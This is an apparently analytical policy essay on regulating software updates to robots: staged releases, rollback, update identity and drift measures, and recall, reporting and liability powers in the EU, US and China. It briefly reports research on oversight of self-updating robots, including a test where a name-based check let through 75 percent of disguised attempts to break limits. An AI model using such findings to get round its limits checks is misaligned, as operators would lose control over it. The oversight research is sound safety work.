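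A maker can build some of these conditions into its update server. *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026) proposes a protocol that releases a batch of changes only if its signature is valid, the required test results are present and the fleet is running a version that the update is allowed to replace. The release then expands in stages. The server can check that the test results exist, but somebody still has to judge whether the tests were any good.

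### Which sites go first, and who bears the risk

A randomly chosen first group of robots can miss the sites where the software will fail. If the group has 100 robots, there is a 36 percent chance that it includes none of the fleet's 100 cold-store robots. The maker should therefore choose some robots from each kind of site. Even so, ten cold-store robots run only 700 hours in a week. By the zero-failure bound, a week without failures rules out only rates above about one failure per 230 hours in cold stores, so they may need a longer first stage than ordinary warehouses.

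Companies may prefer to release a new version first to well-run customers near their own offices. Problems are easier to diagnose at these sites because the staff know what to report and an engineer can visit the same afternoon. But the sites are also likely to have clean sensors, good lighting and trained workers, so a version that does well there may do worse elsewhere.

The people at the first sites are exposed to the new version when there is least evidence about it. If the maker uses the same 100 robots every month, the people who work beside them spend 84 days a year with software that almost nobody has tried. If the maker rotates the robots, each one goes first about once in eight years, but the maker no longer has experienced sites. An employer can agree to go first, perhaps in return for a discount, without the workers near the robot ever hearing about it. Members of a household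 may be in the same position if only the buyer agreed, and their visitors certainly are.

The maker could reduce this risk during the first week by lowering the arm's speed or having the employer keep people outside a fence. The robot would still record any dangerous movement inside the fence, with nobody in reach. But a fenced trial provides no evidence about how the robot behaves when a person steps in front of it, and a slow trial provides little about how it behaves at full speed. At some point, people have to work next to the new version under normal conditions. They should at least know when that starts and how to report a problem.

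### Going back

Rollback means returning a robot to its previous version. It is the main reason a staged release can be quick, because the maker can remove a fault from the fleet before understanding it. Yang and colleagues recommend restoring the last validated combination of firmware, model and calibration settings. An old model might never have been tested with new camera settings.

Some updates are hard to reverse. Restoring the old version can reopen a security hole or remove a speed limit that the maker added after an accident. An employer may also have moved a light curtain to suit the new version. Gao and colleagues call for rollback only "where feasible", and point out that worn motors, gearboxes and brakes need inspection or replacement. If a version brakes too hard for a month, the robot will have thinner brake pads when the old software is restored.

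### The proposals of 2026

The simplest of the 2026 proposals for keeping track of robots whose software changes is already in use. China has begun to give each humanoid robot a permanent 29-character identity code, 周 (2026) reports for the state news agency Xinhua in *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理*. By June 2026, more than 28,000 robots from over 100 companies had codes. The accompanying standard requires every humanoid sold or used in China to be registered. A service company that replaces a key part must link the new part to the robot's code and test the robot again. Xinhua's account does not mention a new test after a software update. The codes could still help authorities find robots with a faulty software version if the register also recorded versions.

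*ICAN-DEPLOY* (Qin, Boukhers and colleagues, 2026) addresses a narrower problem. Many systems identify a robot by a hash, a code calculated from its software. The hash changes whenever the software does, so during a staged release, a certificate tied to the old hash no longer matches the robot. Its method instead calculates the hash from the names of the robot's skills, its policies and a few other fixed items, but not the skills' version numbers. The robot's identity therefore stays the same when version 1.1 of its "grasp" skill replaces version 1.0, but changes if the robot gains a new skill.

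The method was tested on a simulated robot arm in 100 trial releases, each lasting about 30 seconds. The hash stayed the same in all of them, while a comparison hash that included the version numbers took three different values per release. The monitoring program was also made to crash during 50 trials, and the system returned to the old version each time. Without the safeguard for such crashes, the trial version stayed active in all 50. The method has not yet run on a physical robot.

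The experiment shows that the bookkeeping works. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that a stable identity does not mean stable behaviour, since a later version of "grasp" could use much more force under the same hash. Yet they suggest that a system certified once could keep its certificate through any number of such changes. That would be a mistake if the certificate depended on how hard the robot grips. One of their tests also confirms that a trial release with no activity is promoted to full use by default, whereas a safety rule should block it by default.

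*Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same research programme, extends the idea to robots that keep learning. It defines a robot's identity as a hash of a signed commitment that lists what the robot is for, what it must not do, which skills and bodies it may have, and who may update it. The robot can improve within those limits without changing its identity. Any change that widens them, such as permission to use a knife, needs the operator's signature and leaves a public record. This would separate ordinary improvements from new tasks, a distinction the EU's definition of a substantial modification draws poorly.

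The limits are only useful if software can detect when an action would break them. In a software test with 32 disguised attempts to break limits, a check based on the names of actions let 75 percent through, while a program that traced what each action did let none through. However, this worked for a restricted set of computer actions, and nobody has a reliable way to do the same for every action a robot might take in a kitchen. The researchers know of no demonstration that follows a single robot through its whole life under such a scheme.

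Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, would replace the question of whether a robot has a certificate with a measurement of how far it has moved from its certified condition. They define a certified region B, which contains all the acceptable states, and calculate the distance from the robot's current state S to the nearest point in the region:

Δ(t) = d(S(t), B)

The distance is zero while the robot stays inside the region. If the region allows arm speeds up to 1 m/s and an update makes the arm move at 1.2 m/s, the distance in speed is 0.2 m/s. Drift can occur in the model, in the robot's cognitive abilities, in how it performs its work, or in its surroundings. Drift in any of the first three leads to restrictions on the robot. If the surroundings have changed, for example because a warehouse has become a cold store, the robot may be working exactly as before, so the response is to recertify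 it for the new conditions.

ARC-2 has some sensible rules. Restrictions take effect automatically, but only people can relax them. Withdrawing a robot's permission to work is separate from stopping it, so a robot that is moving a patient brings them to a supported position before it stops. A suspended robot can return to work through a supervised trial and an audit, which gives operators less reason to hide problems.

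But ARC-2 is so far only an argument. Eide and Holt report no tests on real or simulated robots, and they propose no thresholds because they have no data to base them on. They also concede that no single number can measure the distance in practice. It isn't clear how to add 0.2 m/s of extra speed to a 3 percent rise in dropped boxes, or how much of either is too much.

Robots that update themselves would be the hardest case for a release process, since there may be no engineer to start the review. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, proposes five layers of protection. Each update should be small, pass a check in simulation, preserve the skills that safety depends on, and still serve the operator's goals. People must also be able to pause the process, restore an earlier state and protect critical parts from any change.

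Researchers have tried some of the components on physical robots. One Unitree G1 humanoid learned to climb stairs with safety limits built into its training, and another crossed a beam 20 centimetres wide 20 times without falling. Nobody appears to have tried the five layers together. Nguyen and colleagues know of no humanoid system that explicitly enforces the third layer, which would block an update that improves average performance but weakens a rarely used safety skill. The retrained arm that drops fewer boxes overall but more of the heavy ones has the same problem, so a certified process for ordinary monthly updates would need this check too.

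### A good process can still release a dangerous version

The obvious objection to certifying a process is that it can still release a version that injures people. Carmakers have elaborate update procedures and still make serious mistakes. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (2026) cites a Jeep update after which vehicles lost drive power, and a Tesla update that often disabled the Autopilot driver-assistance system. In the staged release above, a version that makes a dangerous movement once in a million hours has about a 93 percent chance of completing the 1,000-robot stage without making such a movement.

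Better tests help only partly. The same paper proposes first running the test cases that the old version came closest to failing, so that engineers find faults sooner. This relies on the new version having trouble with roughly the same cases. A retrained policy may fail at something the old one did easily, and the tests for that would run last.

A process certificate may also mislead customers. A warehouse manager who sees a notified body's number on a component could reasonably assume that someone independent has examined the current version, even though the auditors may have last visited eleven months earlier, with eleven versions released since.

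Examining each version would not catch most of these faults either. A notified body with 100 test robots would need the same 3.4 years as the maker to rule out a rate above 10⁻⁶ dangerous movements per hour. A week of testing would miss the same rare faults and delay every correction by a week. A staged release at least collects evidence from real sites and keeps the more frequent faults away from most of the fleet. The faults most likely to get through are also the rarer ones, and a fault with a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour would cause one dangerous movement every ten days across the whole fleet.

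This reply is convincing for a grasping policy behind a working safety stop, because most of the policy's dangerous movements hurt nobody. It is much weaker for a learned function that detects people or keeps a humanoid upright, because a single rare failure can kill. For those functions, it is reasonable to approve the process as well as have each version independently examined, but the approval is a poor substitute for the examination.

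Auditors would have to look at results as well as documents. Module H already gives a notified body access to test data and quality records, so the body could ask which releases the maker halted, how long each decision took, and how many faults customers found before the maker did. If a maker has sent out 30 updates and never halted one, the auditors should ask to see the data from the first 100 robots.

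## Who can stop an update that crosses borders?

A notified body can suspend a maker's approval, but it can't change the software on robots already in use. Only the maker can do that, and if it is slow or unwilling, a public authority has to force it to act. Most of these authorities have power in only one country, while an update server can reach every robot in the fleet.

Suppose a maker in South Korea sends a faulty update to the example fleet. Of the 10,000 robots, 3,000 are in the EU, 3,000 in China and 2,000 in the United States. Most work in warehouses and some in homes. The fault causes a dangerous movement once in 10,000 hours, or about three times a day in the EU, three in China and two in the United States, but at first nobody gets hurt.

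### Recall and withdrawal in the EU

The European Union's Machinery Regulation defines a withdrawal as a measure to keep a product in the supply chain from reaching the market, and a recall as a measure to get a product back from its user. These powers suit a press with a badly welded guard, because dealers can stop selling it and customers can send it back. For the faulty update, a withdrawal would protect future buyers but leave all 3,000 robots running. A recall in this sense would mean shipping them all back, even though the maker could replace the faulty file overnight.

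The definitions fit safety software sold separately a little better, because it counts as a product itself. Withdrawing it would mean taking the file off the server, which would stop the release. But a customer who returns the file may still have a copy running on the robot.

The duty to take corrective action fills most of this gap. A manufacturer may bring a robot back into conformity instead of recalling it, and a rollback does this if the old version conformed. National market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale or in use, can demand the same. The European Union's general law on market surveillance, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), lists their options, which include making sure that the product no longer presents a risk, making it inoperable and warning its users immediately. The list is open-ended, so an authority could probably order the maker to roll back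 the update or keep the arms switched off until a correction is ready.

An authority can also act when a robot meets every technical requirement but is still dangerous. That could include a robot whose update did not require a new assessment.

If the maker doesn't comply, the authority must ensure that the robots are withdrawn, recalled or restricted from sale. It can't carry out a rollback itself, because the robots accept only files signed with the maker's key. In serious cases, the 2019 Regulation also lets authorities require that access to a company's website or app be restricted. It is doubtful whether this power covers an update server, and blocking the server would also keep the correction from robots that already have the faulty version.

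An authority must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before it issues an order. In those two weeks, the robots in the EU would make about 42 dangerous movements. If the matter is urgent, the authority can act first and hear the company afterwards.

When a national authority issues an order, the company must correct the affected robots throughout the EU. Authorities in other member states presume that a product found non-compliant in one country is also non-compliant in theirs, unless their own investigation shows otherwise. If a serious risk extends beyond one country, the authority must also alert the Commission through a rapid exchange system.

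Authorities have difficulty finding out about dangerous updates. A manufacturer must inform them of a dangerous robot "immediately", but the duty sets no deadline in hours. A manufacturer that quietly rolls back a bad version must still report it, though it might be tempted to treat the rollback as routine maintenance.

Authorities can also investigate on their own. They may demand access to embedded software, or buy a robot under a cover identity and reverse-engineer it. These powers are strong, but when software is updated monthly, laboratory findings may be out of date before they are ready.

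The incident-reporting rules due in August 2028 should help, but only for high-risk AI. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade expects relatively few machines to meet that threshold at present, according to its *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026), written for Northern Ireland, where the Machinery Regulation also applies.

### The importer never sees the file

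When a manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer must check before the sale that the manufacturer has carried out the conformity assessment and prepared the documents. Customs officers can also stop a dangerous machine at the port. But the update goes straight from a server in South Korea to a robot in Rotterdam, so neither the importer nor a customs officer gets a chance to check it.

If the importer has reason to believe that the robot no longer conforms, it must still take corrective action and, if there is a risk, inform the authorities. EU law also requires each machine to have a company established in the EU that answers to the authorities for it. This company can be the importer or a representative that the manufacturer has appointed in writing.

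So a Dutch inspector has a company to contact, but it may be unable to fix the software. It has no signing key and may not know that the maker sent an update. It can warn customers, tell them to switch the robots off and stop selling the ones in its warehouse. The update does not make it the manufacturer, because somebody else changed the robots.

The authority can put the most pressure on the maker by threatening to bar it from the EU market. This should work on a company that wants to sell more robots in Europe. The threat is much weaker against a company that has left the market, and useless if the company has gone bankrupt and nobody can sign a corrected update. Switching the robots off may then be the only remedy.

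An authority in one EU country that can't obtain the information it needs can ask an authority in another, which normally has 30 days to supply it. This procedure does not extend to South Korea. The Machinery Regulation lets authorities exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU, but only under a confidentiality agreement. Without one, a German inspector who finds the fault in the maker's logs may be unable to send those logs to American or South Korean regulators.

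### The United States

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) is the relevant American agency for warehouse robots. Employers report deaths and certain serious injuries to OSHA but not near misses, so the agency could go weeks without learning of a fault that causes two dangerous movements a day across the country.

OSHA's powers also concern employers. Its *Robotics* page states that the agency has no specific standards for the robotics industry. According to Control Design's *Educating OSHA compliance officers on robot safety*, OSHA can issue a citation only if there is a hazard, an employee exposed to it, and a violation of either a standard or the employer's general duty to keep workers safe. The agency's manual has a chapter on robots that can support a citation, but Orr & Reno's *OSHA Updates the Safety Guidance for Industrial Robots* stresses that the chapter is guidance,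 not a rule.

It is easier to blame an employer for continuing to use a robot it knows is dangerous than for an update that arrived overnight. OSHA could press a warehouse to switch off its robots, and if the danger is imminent, it can ask a court for an order. It has no comparable power to make a foreign software company roll back an update at every site.

Home robots come under the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which deals with the companies that make and sell products. CPSC's *Duty To Report Questions* tells manufacturers, importers and sellers to report within 24 hours of obtaining reportable information. A company unsure whether its information is reportable normally has up to ten business days to investigate, according to Risk Management Magazine's *The Importance of Timely Product Safety Reporting* (2026). The duty applies even if the company hasn't found the defect or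 its cause, which suits learned policies because a maker may know that its robots swing towards people long before it knows why.

The CPSC's remedies also suit software better than the EU's definition of a recall. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (2025), a legal guide, lists design changes among the possible corrective actions. When the agency judges a company's plan, the statute reproduced in OpenJurist's *15 USC 2064* requires it to consider whether a repair changes what the product is meant to do. If a rollback makes a robot safe but unable to do the job its owner bought it for, such as loading the dishwasher, the agency would have to take that into account.

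The American rules therefore offer more protection from a robot that folds towels in a living room than from a heavier one in a warehouse. Employers are supposed to provide the missing protection, but they, like households, can't correct the maker's software.

### China

China also has separate interim rules on consumer product recalls, in force since January 2020. Under these rules, a recall includes repairs, corrected warnings and other measures that remove a defect or reduce the risk, so a software fix sent over the network should qualify. The rules define a defect as an unreasonable danger common to a batch, model or category of product, which fits a shared software fault rather well.

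In China, companies must report to the provincial market regulator within two working days if they find that a product has caused, or could cause, death or serious injury. The same deadline applies if they have recalled a product outside China. If the Korean maker recalled its home robots in the United States, the Chinese authorities should hear of it within days. A foreign maker can name an organisation to handle recalls in China. If it doesn't, the rules treat the importer as the producer, although the importer has no way to correct the software.

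A company that disagrees with a recall notice has ten working days to object. If its objection fails and it still does nothing, the State Administration for Market Regulation, China's national regulator, can order the recall. A company that fails to report and then ignores an order to correct the failure pays a fine of only 10,000 to 30,000 yuan, or about $1,500 to $4,500.

Chinese regulators find many defects themselves. Of 1,081 consumer product recalls in 2025, 970 followed investigations by the authorities, according to gmt8press' *Last year, our country implemented a total of 1081 consumer product recalls* (2026). Reports from companies may have prompted some of those investigations.

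These rules don't apply to a robot in a warehouse, where work-safety authorities supervise the employer and can order it to stop using dangerous equipment.

China's better-known initiative is a system of standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI, usually called HEIS after the conference where it appeared in February 2026. Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026) reports that more than 120 organisations developed it. It has six parts: common terms, computing, limbs and components, complete machines, applications, and safety and ethics. It covers a robot's whole life cycle, so it could eventually include standards for updates.

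HEIS is a plan for writing standards, and it gives nobody the power to stop a robot. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a government draft that aims to have at least 100 standards by 2028. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that six national standards were approved in the autumn. The one it names, on how robots perceive their surroundings, has the prefix GB/T, which marks a recommended standard.

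Binding rules are at an earlier stage. Yin Chengxin, an official of the committee behind HEIS, told Yang (2026), a reporter for a Chinese electronics newspaper, that several mandatory safety standards had reached the research phase. The committee also plans an accident database and a safety condition for entering the market. Yin acknowledged that the technology changes monthly and sometimes weekly, much faster than committees normally write standards.

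The accident database could be the most useful of these plans. Combined with the robots' identity codes and a record of software versions, it could show whether accidents in different provinces involved the same update.

The newest official text covers research and development. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports that the guidelines, issued on 30 November, call for ways to suspend, adjust or terminate a robot's operation. A stop button on each robot would meet that requirement, but stopping 3,000 robots at once also requires someone with the authority to give the order and a maker able to carry it out.

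The situation in the three places looks like this:

| Robot | Who has to report, and when | Who hears of it | What that authority can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine under the EU Regulation | Maker or importer, immediately | National market surveillance authority | Correction by the maker, probably including a halt or rollback; otherwise withdrawal or recall |
| US, warehouse | Employer, 8 or 24 hours after a death or certain serious injuries | OSHA | Action by the employer |
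| US, home | Maker, importer or seller, within 24 hours of having reportable information | CPSC | Correction by the company, including a repair |
| China, warehouse | Employer, after an accident | Work-safety authority | Action by the employer |
| China, home | Maker or seller, within two working days | Provincial market regulator | Recall, which can be a repair |

### What mutual recognition covers

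Countries can spare companies repeated tests by recognising each other's certificates. In a typical agreement, each side accepts test reports and certificates from approved bodies in the other country, but those bodies must test to the rules of the country where the product will be sold. The EU's 1998 agreement with the United States covers fields such as telecommunications equipment but has no chapter on machinery. Most robots also have no certificate that another country could recognise, because their makers declare conformity themselves.

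Even without a mutual agreement, Great Britain will continue to recognise EU machinery requirements, including the CE mark, according to the British memorandum. This simplifies trade, but it also means that Britain accepts robots under a system that sends few updates back for assessment.

Robot Today's *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape* (2026) explains that China's HEIS grades a humanoid robot's intelligence on five levels, but that the grade has no standing in the United States or Europe. An American integrator has to assess the installation as if the grade did not exist. Robot Today also says that HEIS certifies robots, but official accounts describe it only as a framework for standards.

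China wants more influence over international standards. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global guidelines on industrial embodied intelligence drafting begins* (2026) reports that work on global guidelines started in July. Shared standards would help a maker test one version for several markets.

Even a perfect agreement on certificates would not deal with the faulty update. The certificate covers a version examined months ago, and recognising it abroad does not tell other countries that the current version is dangerous. China's requirement that foreign recalls be reported is more useful here, and it works without any agreement between governments.

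### Who pays for a bad update

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*). An injured person still has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm.

The Directive treats software as a product. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably didn't exist when it sold the product, but not if the defect comes from a software update under its control or from the lack of an update needed for safety. The manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates. It makes no difference whether it planned the update before the sale, so machinery law's exemption for planned changes does not apply here.

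If the maker is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue the importer, even if the importer never saw the file. This gives importers a reason to demand both advance notice of updates and a contractual right to have them stopped, neither of which the Machinery Regulation provides.

Evidence should also be easier to obtain. Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* lists new rules on access to evidence. Under these rules, a court could order the maker to disclose the safety log that machinery law gives workers no right to see. The paper also lists rebuttable presumptions, which let a court assume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, unless the company shows otherwise.

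Member states have to apply the new rules from 9 December 2026. Less than four months before that date, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished changing their laws and that twelve other states had drafts. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely on the Directive itself against a company. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that business representatives have warned of inconsistent national laws and want guidance, particularly on the presumptions.

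The new rules cover only products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, so a robot sold in 2024 stays under the old ones. It is less clear which rules apply if that robot receives a faulty update in 2027. Someone injured as a result could argue that the update is itself a new product, since software now counts as one, but courts have not yet decided this.

### Can liability replace advance approval?

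Liability has a clear advantage over approval because it applies to every version. No official has to decide in advance whether an update is important enough to examine. The maker knows its software best, and if it expects to pay for injuries, it has a reason to test each release and quickly halt a bad one.

Liability gives a maker less reason to test an update if the maker can't pay for all the harm a fault could cause. Suppose each update has a 0.1 percent chance of a fault that seriously injures 100 people, at a cost of €1 million per person. The expected cost is 0.001 × €100 million, or €100,000 per update, so a test that halves the risk is worth €50,000 to a maker that would pay in full. If the maker has only €20 million in assets and insurance, its expected loss is €20,000, and the same test is worth only €10,000. This matters most for rare faults that affect a whole fleet, because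 separate accidents seldom cost enough to bankrupt a company.

Compulsory insurance would help, and insurers might ask better questions than auditors. But they would have little data on faults caused by updates, and one bad update could produce hundreds of claims at once.

Liability also doesn't cover near misses. The Directive compensates people for injuries, including psychological harm, and for damage to private property. If the Korean update causes eight dangerous movements a day in the three markets without hurting anyone, there is no claim to bring. The Directive doesn't cover the employer's lost production either, so whether the employer can recover it depends on its contract with the maker. A claim also takes months or years, while a halt has to happen within hours. Liability therefore gives a maker good reason to be careful, but it can't replace an authority that can order a halt.

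### The cost of national approval

Each country could instead require its own approval of every update before robots there install it. This would give its authority a real chance to reject an update, but it would also delay corrections. Suppose the Korean maker has a correction ready, and approval takes 10 days in the EU, 30 in the United States and 60 in China (these times are invented). If the robots make 3 dangerous movements a day in the EU, 2 in the United States and 3 in China, they would make 3 × 10 + 2 × 30 + 3 × 60 = 270 while the correction awaited approval.

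The regional versions would also diverge. With monthly releases, machines in China would always be about two versions behind those in South Korea. The maker would have to adapt each security patch to several versions and test it on all of them. Attackers could also study a patch released in one country to find the vulnerability still open in another.

Evidence would also accumulate more slowly if each region ran its own version. The whole fleet needs 30 failure-free days to rule out a failure rate above 10⁻⁶ per hour, but the 3,000 robots in the EU would need 100 days and the 2,000 in the United States would need 150.

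However, the delay keeps one faulty update from reaching every robot in the world at once, and it lets slower countries learn from faster ones. In effect, this is a staged release across borders, but an unfair one, because people in the country with the quickest authority always get each month's update first.

Authorities could avoid the worst delays by requiring approval only for updates that let a robot do more, such as move faster or take on a new task. The maker could then immediately stop its robots, slow them down or return them to an approved version, and report the change afterwards. A correction that retrains the policy is harder to classify because it is both an urgent fix and an untried new version.
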